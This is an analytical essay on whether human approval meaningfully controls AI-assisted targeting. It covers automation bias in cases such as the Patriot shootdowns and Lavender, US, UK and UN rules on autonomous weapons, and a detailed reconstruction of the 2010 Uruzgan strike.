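During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Hornet for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because the units habitually defaulted to the automated settings.

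According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Patriot had sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew could see only the Tornado's track and the software's classification of it on their screen, so they had very little from which they could tell that the software was wrong.

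The crew needed another source of information, such as a good connection to a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was. More suspicion alone might not have solved the problem, because Iraq was firing real ballistic missiles at the time, and a crew that hesitated over every alert could have let one through.

Human approval can be useless when people have too little time to check a suggestion, even if the information they need exists. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, Israeli software that assigns people in Gaza a level of suspicion. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender identified around 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The investigation also reported that people often approved Lavender's suggestions in under 20 seconds, and that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that error rate applied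 to the whole list, Lavender wrongly identified about 3,700 people.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post article and attribute the outcome to how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. The remedy depends on which account is right. If reviewers rushed, they needed more time, but if commanders had accepted a low standard of certainty, a careful reviewer could apply the rules correctly and still approve many wrong targets.

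Fatigue is also a problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested undersea threat detection and found that software highlighting possible threats did not improve people's performance when they were alert. As they grew tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. Tired operators may therefore be most confident when their decisions most need checking.

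In September 2026, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A record that an operator pressed the approval button does not demonstrate control, because it does not show whether she could have known that the target was wrong. Better evidence would include how long she looked, what she could see besides the software's label, and how often she rejected alerts that turned out to be wrong.

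### Should a person have the last word?

In 2026 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published two essays that take nearly opposite views of the operator's final decision. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that late human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a machine's errors. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, defends human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*.

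Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which could be carrying explosives or a family. They must judge from its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. If these cues are regular enough to guide a person, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the person relies on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, her override is no safer than the machine's decision. He gives a similar answer to the objection that every battle is different, arguing that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also confuse a frightened human with seconds to decide.

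He also argues that someone has to choose between missing real threats and attacking harmless vans, because no system can eliminate both errors. Commanders and designers should make this choice in advance, in line with the rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to each operator. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but would not be the main check on each attack.

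In the earlier example, suppose the designers make the software stricter, so that it finds only 70 per cent of lawful targets but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other objects. It then produces 35 right alerts and about 10 wrong ones, so 79 per cent of its alerts are right before anyone reviews them. That is almost as accurate as the original software with an operator who stops 80 per cent of wrong alerts. However, more lawful targets escape, 15 out of 50 instead of nine or ten. Santoro wants this kind of trade-off settled before the battle.

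Ramos draws on a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. His men had been fighting for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he does not want a machine to make such a decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. In close ground combat, soldiers have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He and the military analyst Oleksii Hetman both think that software does not understand such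 a scene the way a person does.

Ramos's story does not support his conclusion very well. He had the human judgement he defends and three sources that agreed, and he still made the wrong decision. The firefight is better evidence for using a machine to check a human. His argument about intent is stronger, because the aircraft and mammogram experiments tested only recognition. Whether a man carrying a long object is a fighter or a farmer depends on things a camera may not pick up.

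Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator knows nothing that the machine does not. This was largely true of the Patriot crew, who had a minute to decide and the software's own classification. A Ukrainian drone team knows more than the machine when it has watched a road for hours through a second drone, or has just heard by radio that civilians are leaving a village. Such information could "in principle" be built into a model, but the drone about to attack does not have it. Santoro suggests watching for signs of a wider failure, but operators would still need to check each target when the first few mistakes could kill many people.

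An operator's veto is most useful in slow attacks with more than one source of information, and least useful in fast defence against missiles. The best way to settle the argument would be to compare error rates for people and machines doing the same military task, but neither essay gives them.

### How could armies make reviewers better?

The cadets' results support training as a remedy, and so do those of the very experienced radiologists, who resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. But even these radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, and their advantage came from years of practice. A short introduction to AI could do more harm than good if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most.

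Operators who train with faulty software may learn its mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. When the researchers took the AI away, people kept making its mistakes, possibly because they had learned its way of classifying. An operator who learned to recognise trucks from the software's labels might therefore be poor at noticing wrong labels. Armies could reduce this risk by teaching recruits to identify vehicles before letting them use the software.

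A second reviewer could also help. Suppose two operators must both approve each attack, and each independently passes 90 per cent of right alerts and stops 80 per cent of wrong ones. About two of the 48 wrong alerts would get past both, and about 95 per cent of attacks would be on lawful targets. If each operator stopped only 20 per cent of wrong alerts, about 55 per cent of attacks would be on lawful targets.

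This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which none of the experiments above tested. If both see the same blurry image and the same label, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners agreed but were wrong. A second reviewer would be more useful if she had a different camera angle or did not see the first reviewer's answer. Adding her would also slow each decision or require more staff, which matters because one operator can already keep up with only a few weapons if they find targets often.

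Armies are under pressure to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. This is more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty, such as "truck, 60 per cent", would show operators where to look more closely. Some indirect evidence suggests that this works. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The description had almost no effect on civilians of the same age and education, so people may have to learn how to use such information. A general warning is probably not enough, because people followed Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though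 it stated that it was fallible.

Explanations have less predictable effects. They made the Israeli personnel less averse to the AI and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. But an explanation that only makes people more willing to approve attacks will also lead them to approve more wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite research in which the most effective designs got people to check the output themselves.

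Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But in their own study, participants had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps only if people have enough evidence to form a view they can defend.

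Testing before deployment can do more than any of these measures because it can reduce the number of mistakes that reach the operator. Suppose engineers improve the software in the original example so that it still finds 90 per cent of lawful targets but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other objects. Even if the operator becomes complacent and stops only 20 per cent of the wrong alerts, 84 per cent of attacks will be on lawful targets. That is slightly better than the result with the original software and an operator who stops 80 per cent of wrong alerts.

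Operators are likely to become complacent about software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software can also lead an army to attack more often. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses how such systems let armies find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. If the share of wrong attacks halves but the number of attacks triples, the number of wrong attacks rises by half.

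A good test would therefore cover the operator and the software together. Like the mammogram researchers, an army could plant known mistakes among the alerts during realistic exercises, with poor video, tired operators and the usual time pressure. If an operator sees 100 false alerts and stops 35 of them, her commanders know roughly how much protection her approval provides. They would have to repeat the test after each major software update, because an operator who has learned to catch the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new version's.

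## What does a human-in-the-loop requirement actually require?

A human-in-the-loop requirement usually requires less than its name suggests. American, British and Russian officials speak of human judgement, oversight or control, but none of these terms requires a person to approve each attack. The main American rule even allows weapons that pick their own targets, if senior officials have approved the weapons. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a text about human control, but the text has no legal force, and governments have given themselves until 2028 to develop it into an agreement.

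### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". That includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. Drones with last-stage guidance and guided missiles such as the AMRAAM are semi-autonomous.

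The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including whether its use would be lawful, and doesn't require hands-on control. A commander can make all of these decisions hours before a drone finds its target.

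Imagine that the US Army wants a drone that searches ten kilometres of road for up to 40 minutes and attacks any military truck it recognises. Nobody will approve the individual truck. The directive does not forbid this drone, but senior officials have to review it twice:

- **Before formal development**, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve it.
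- **Before troops receive it**, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The Army must also test the drone in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The drone has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further instructions from the operator. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand. If machine learning changes how the drone works, the Army has to test it again.

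These requirements are serious, but they mostly apply before launch. An operator who approves each attack can notice that a school bus is beside the truck, which the officials who approved the design two years earlier had no way to know.

The review also has gaps. The deputy secretary of defence can waive it when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons must pass tests but do not need the senior review. A manufacturer could therefore avoid that review by adding an approval step, even a perfunctory one.

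### AI that "initiates actions"

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. Bloomberg's journalists saw it, and NDTV carried their report, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, which contains the six-step kill chain. The new edition says that a human initiates actions in current "human in the loop" systems. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

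A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The manual and the statement can both be accurate, because the manual describes a possible future and the statement describes the present. But the official's assurance covers only "critical operational decisions". If launching a drone counts as the critical decision, a human is in the loop even when the drone then picks its own target. Horowitz's operational loop has the same weakness. The claim that AI does not select or strike targets is much firmer, but it is only a press statement, and the Pentagon can change its practice without breaking any rule.

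The manual is vague too. Software initiates an action both when it sends a reconnaissance drone to look at a suspicious vehicle, which few people would object to, and when it sends an armed drone to destroy the vehicle. The phrase "human monitoring" does not distinguish between these cases or specify how many weapons one person may monitor.

NDTV also reports that the manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The manual sees "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. A new version of Directive 3000.09 may provide them, since a presidential memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

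### British, Australian, Russian and Chinese wordings

Britain's rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight". Oversight is arguably a weaker word than judgement, because someone who watches a countdown, ready to press stop, is overseeing the weapon. Britain has also had a stricter rule, that humans always choose the targets, but officials have been considering dropping it. They could do so without changing the requirement for appropriate oversight.

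Australia treats control as something that many people exercise over the life of a weapon. At the UN talks in 2019, it described a "system of control" that includes design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This is a realistic description of how armies work, since an operator's approval does little good if the weapon is badly designed. But it also means a government can remove the operator's approval and still cite the other parts of the system as evidence of human control.

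At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the laws of war and said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves (United Nations, transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Russia could therefore claim human control over a drone that finds its own targets, as the V2U reportedly does, because a person launched it.

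China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. Such a weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, and it would allow a drone with a working off switch. At the September meeting, China's delegate supported developing further rules but did not say what they should contain.

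| Country | Wording or position | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No, but most autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and use |
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight" | Not under this wording, though a separate rule has had humans choose targets |
| Australia | Control at many stages of a weapon's life | Not necessarily |
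| Russia | Human control in forms that each state chooses | No |
| China | No weapons that are lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-evolving | Apparently not |

None of these wordings includes the details that would make human approval effective, such as a minimum time to look at the target or a source of information besides the software's label.

### Congress and Anthropic

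American lawmakers have tried to put firmer limits on the Pentagon. The Kelly amendment would write human authority over the use of force into law, and a House proposal would revise the directive. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules will become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

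A law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. The defence acts for fiscal 2024 to 2026 only require the Pentagon to inform Congress. If it changes the directive, it must notify Congress within 30 days and explain why. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and disclose any waiver of the senior review. Members of Congress can use these reports to object, but the reports do not give them a veto.

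A supplier can also try to impose a limit. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, has supplied its software to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. NDTV reports that the company fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons".

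In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which does not require a human to make the final decision. But the condition covered only Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon could look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Amodei's argument about reliability would also weaken if the technology became reliable, whereas someone who thinks only people should decide to kill would still object.

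### What the UN expert group agreed

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group held 30 days of formal meetings on "a set of elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement whose legal status governments would settle later. The group adopted the elements by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026.

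The text starts by describing a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the word "capable" shortly before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He said that the test is what the system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to go by its purpose or primary function. A Hornet that can pick its own target would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even on a flight where the link holds and an operator confirms the target.

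In den Bosch also addressed attacks on groups. If an attack's planners have identified a particular formation of tanks, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they tell the weapon to attack any tank it finds, they have only named a class, and the weapon counts as autonomous. The American directive makes a similar distinction with the phrase "specific target groups". This distinction helps classify the swarm sent after tanks that then scatter, because a drone that cannot tell the chosen formation's tanks from others is in practice attacking a class.

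Sari thinks the description may be too broad. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have left out anything the weapon can work without, such as a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The final version covers components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it, because sensors and software in a network can join and leave an attack as circumstances change. Under the final wording, systems such as Delta or Maven might count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever they send it targets. Governments might then have to review the legality of these systems as they do for new weapons, which would be a step towards CSIS's wider definition.

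Others feared the definition would be too narrow. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged members not to weaken the draft (ICRC, 2026). After the adoption, a rights group thought the definition had become weaker, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

### How much human control is in the text?

The expert group agreed that weapons can comply with international law only if humans exercise judgement and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In den Bosch told members that the text also specifies how people exercise that control and lists measures to support it. A Human Rights Watch statement from the last week of the talks (2026) mentions two measures in the draft: only a human should be able to change the weapon's targets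 and mission parameters, and people should be able to deactivate it.

A drone can satisfy both without anyone approving its attacks. The crew sets the road, the time limit and the type of truck before launch, the drone cannot change these settings, and an operator can switch it off while the link lasts. A rule that a person must approve each attack would in effect ban the use of the capability that defines these weapons. The group agreed only to restrict weapons that cannot comply with the law.

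The wording changed during the talks. The draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) has "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several countries wanted to make this binding for the whole life of a weapon. Human Rights Watch asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but on the last day the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment". With that word order, a government could argue that software may provide the control as long as a person provides the judgement.

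Turkey, a major producer of armed drones, also put its interpretation on record. Its delegate said that these phrases create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the provision on mission parameters still lets a weapon navigate and protect itself within limits a person has authorised. Turkey's statement does not bind anyone else, but it shows that a government may accept the text and still think it has conceded little.

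Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on last-minute changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, and not to other branches of law, such as human rights law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its disappointment is to be expected, but Austria also told the September meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute.

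The loss of predictability and reliability is probably the most serious problem for human control, since an operator cannot sensibly authorise a weapon without knowing how it will behave. Part of this idea remains in the measures for reducing risk, which In den Bosch said are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The chair had already removed his own paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, and he explains why in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" could have made existing legal duties look optional. He found no wording that avoided both problems, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

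### "Develop", not "negotiate"

The convention's members met again in November 2026 for a review conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The members did not agree to negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members chose "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

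The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group can also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference created no new restrictions on any weapon.

By September, 76 states backed negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership, but the convention works by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block what most members want. The ICRC cites a larger figure, the 163 states that supported a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Some of those states may want only a political declaration, so 163 is not a count of states that favour a treaty.

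Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate goes further than the last one because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just a set of elements. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Two years is a long time given how quickly drones in Ukraine have changed in the past year.

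States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, without everyone's consent. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. Russia's delegate called it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons in any other forum.

### Is existing law enough?

Both sides agree that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The two sides disagree about whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own.

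The United States and Russia think they do not, and prefer national guidelines. On this view, the law binds the people who use a weapon, whatever technology is in it, so they still have their duties when software selects the target. Each country can then work out how much human judgement a particular weapon needs. The automatic mode of the Phalanx shows the appeal of this flexibility. Russia's delegate also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that attacks cause. That may be true of some of them, but he offered no error rates to support it.

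Existing law may also be stricter than its defenders suggest. If an operator has a clear picture, a working link and enough time, checking the target is surely a feasible precaution, and an army that skips the check could already be breaking the law. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances, so the same drone on the same road may need approval one day and not the next. Once a jammer cuts the link, nobody can check the target, and the commander can argue that the decision at launch was the only precaution available.

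Supporters of binding rules worry about what the commander can know at launch. Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. If the American drone searches a road for 40 minutes, the road may be empty of civilians at launch and crowded with families fleeing a village half an hour later. The commander's judgement about civilian harm, though sound at launch, would then be out of date. The American directive requires limits on time and area but sets no figures, and another country could allow a six-hour search.

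Austria's delegate warned that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The UN human rights office fears that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will get hold of them. It also doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and it is concerned about accountability. Existing law holds commanders as well as operators accountable.

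The case for specific rules is strong for weapons that search large areas for a long time, especially where civilians use the same roads and vehicles as soldiers. It is much weaker for a ship's defences on the open sea. The main practical objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Russia stayed out, a treaty would do little about the drones Russia uses against Ukraine, but could still restrain other buyers and make exports harder.

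Even the leading treaty proposals would not require a person to approve every attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and radars, rather than a civilian van carrying shells.

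Under the ICRC's rules, a Harpy could still dive into an enemy radar without a person approving the attack, but a sentry gun like the South Korean one could not fire at a person on its own. A drone hunting for supplies could attack an army truck without approval, but not a civilian van carrying shells. Its software would therefore need to distinguish a military truck from a civilian one painted the same green.

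## Who in the chain of command is the human in the loop?

The human in the loop is usually the person with engagement authority, who can permit or refuse an attack on a particular target. But this person may never see the target. In February 2010 an American officer in Uruzgan, a province of Afghanistan, approved a strike on three vehicles many kilometres away, relying on radio reports from a drone crew in Nevada. The strike killed up to 23 civilians. Nobody had told him that video analysts in Florida doubted the vehicles were moving to attack his troops.

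### From the rules of engagement to the weapon

Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. A senior commander set the rules of engagement months ago, without knowing about this depot. Staff officers now develop the target by studying images and intercepted messages, working out who lives nearby, and proposing a weapon and a time. A legal adviser reads their file and advises whether the attack would be lawful. The holder of engagement authority, perhaps a general, hears a briefing and approves or refuses the attack. If it is approved, an operator releases the weapon.

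The American targeting manual calls this deliberate targeting. It uses the term dynamic targeting for attacks on targets that appear too late for such planning, such as a rocket launcher that has just fired and will drive away within ten minutes. The same posts exist in both cases, but the people in them see different things and have very different amounts of time. The times in the table are rough illustrations.

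| Person | Planned attack on the depot | Attack on the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Superior who sets the rules of engagement | Sees no particular target; has weeks or months to write the rules | Same rules, no time spent on this target |
| Staff | See images and intelligence from many days; have days or weeks | See live video and radio reports, often while following other operations; have minutes |
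| Legal adviser | Sees the whole file; has hours or days | Sees whatever is on the screen, if anyone calls; has minutes |
| Holder of engagement authority | Sees a summary of the file; has minutes or hours | Hears radio reports and may see video; has minutes |
| Operator | Sees the order and usually live video; has minutes | Sees live video; has seconds or minutes |

In the planned attack, the operator may know the least about why the depot is a target but may be the only person who sees a school bus pull up beside it. In the quick attack, the staff and the lawyer have little time to contribute, so much more depends on the commander and the operator.

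The kind of target also determines who has to approve the attack. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Geographical Imaginations' reconstruction of the Uruzgan strike, explains that the ground commander needed clearance from an air operations centre in Qatar to attack a "high-value individual", such as a senior Taliban leader. He could approve an attack without that clearance if he judged that the vehicles posed an imminent threat to his troops. The controller who directed aircraft for him told investigators that the commander believed a senior Taliban figure was in the vehicles, but the commander said he had ruled this out. He treated the vehicles as an imminent threat, so the decision stayed with him. The people who describe a target can therefore also affect how many others have to approve the attack.

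### What each person knew in Uruzgan

Far more is public about this strike than about most others. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation fills about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for the campaign group Article 36, Holder (2021) called it the only public record of an armed drone crew during a live operation.

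At 3 a.m. on 21 February, an American special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were preparing to attack them. The crew of an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft, spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. A Predator's crew also began watching the vehicles, and had to follow them alone when the AC-130 ran low on fuel at about 5:30. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban persecuted. According to Holder, they were travelling together and in the dark for safety.

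| People | Where they were | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | Nevada | Live video, radio contact with the air controller, text messages from the analysts | A clear view of the passengers |
| Video analysts | Florida | The same video and a digital map | Radio contact with the air controller, and knowledge of what the crew told him |
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod | The crew's radio reports, intercepted Taliban messages, advice from Afghan colleagues | A view of the vehicles, and the analysts' doubts about where they were going |
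| Special forces headquarters | Kandahar | The video on a large screen, maps, written reports | A lawyer in the operations room until shortly after 8 a.m. |
| Helicopter crews | In the air or at nearby bases | Radio traffic and a warning that troops were in contact with the enemy | The drone's video |

Information changed as people passed it on. At 5:36 the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The drone's sensor operator did not believe them. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report rifles, and told the air controller that there were two "possible" children. About two hours later, the controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers, and the crew answered "early teens" without asking the analysts. The analysts then agreed, and reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller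 replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Shortly before 7 a.m., two American fighter jets flew over the vehicles, which then turned west instead of continuing south towards Khod. The lead analyst followed them on her map and wrote to the drone crew that they were "too far away from blue forces [the Americans and their allies] to be flanking". The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that the jets had frightened the occupants. Nobody passed the analyst's assessment to the air controller. The pilot later told investigators that he thought it safest for the soldiers on the ground to assume that the vehicles might still be flanking them.

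The helicopter crews also misunderstood the situation on the ground. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using the informal term "AirTIC". By the time the request reached the helicopter unit, it had become a "TIC", or "troops in contact", meaning soldiers were already exchanging fire with the enemy. The crews took off thinking a small team they knew well was about to be overrun.

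At Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. He watched the video and woke nobody. His replacement arrived at 7:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and did not think an attack was imminent. He fetched the headquarters' lawyer to review the situation. But at 8:20 a colonel at a higher headquarters called, and the commander at Kandahar understood him to want a strike.

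At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which by then were 21 kilometres from Khod. Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25 minutes. Village elders named 23 dead, while the American investigators counted 15 or 16.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises what went wrong. The ground commander had waited patiently for hours, but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going. The drone crew had reported inaccurately, and the headquarters had failed to give him the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

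Better communication might not have given him the full truth, because the analysts made mistakes too. They reported possible weapons, and an hour before the strike they counted 21 men and no women. But they were right about the direction of travel, which was enough to question whether his troops were in immediate danger. The Americans used a procedure meant for urgent threats, but they had been watching the vehicles for more than three hours. That was enough time to ask more questions, yet the right information did not reach him.

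### Were the participants only trying to satisfy the rules?

Holder thinks the participants asked the wrong question. The American rules required "positive identification", reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. They also let soldiers attack in response to "hostile intent", the threat of an imminent use of force, and stated that "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate. In practice, the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movements they could describe as tactical manoeuvring. Holder argues that they concentrated on meeting these requirements and never seriously considered that the passengers might be civilians.

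This account of the drone crew is persuasive. When the crew saw no rifles, they assumed the men had left them in the vehicles, and when the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. But the account is less fair to the analysts, who disputed the crew's interpretation, and to the day officer at Kandahar, who went to find a lawyer. Holder also acknowledges that one incident cannot show how often this happens.

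The investigators found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, though McHale thought the strike went against the intent of an order to reduce civilian casualties. So a lawful approval by the right person is weak evidence that anyone has checked the target well.

### Operator, commander or organisation?

One view is that the human in the loop is the operator who presses the button. This fits a small drone team fairly well, since the pilot watches the target and flies the weapon into it. In Uruzgan, however, the helicopter crews who fired had not watched the vehicles through the night and believed there was an emergency. The Predator crew had watched for hours but did not fire, and the timing of the strike seems to have surprised them.

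Operators can still be a useful check. The AC-130 crew wanted to attack the vehicles earlier that night, but could not establish that they were hostile, so the rules did not let the crew fire.

Another answer is the commander who sets the target, the area and the time. In Uruzgan, the helicopters needed the ground commander's approval for this particular attack. He was in the loop in the strict sense that a person authorised the attack, but he did so in the mistaken belief that the target was an armed Taliban convoy.

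The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that looking for a single human is a mistake, because an army exercises control through the whole organisation. Planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers, commanders and operators each contribute part of the judgement. This describes the planned attack on the depot well. A pilot who releases a bomb on coordinates through cloud cannot see the target, but many people may have studied it for weeks.

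The person who decides may lack information that others in the organisation have. In Uruzgan, the analysts and the day officer between them had good reasons to doubt the threat, but the commander did not hear those reasons. Sharing control can also encourage people to leave hard questions to someone else. When the drone crew discussed whether the possible harm to children would be acceptable, the pilot said he was not very worried "from our standpoint", because the ground commander had to decide. But the commander depended on the crew to tell him who was in the vehicles.

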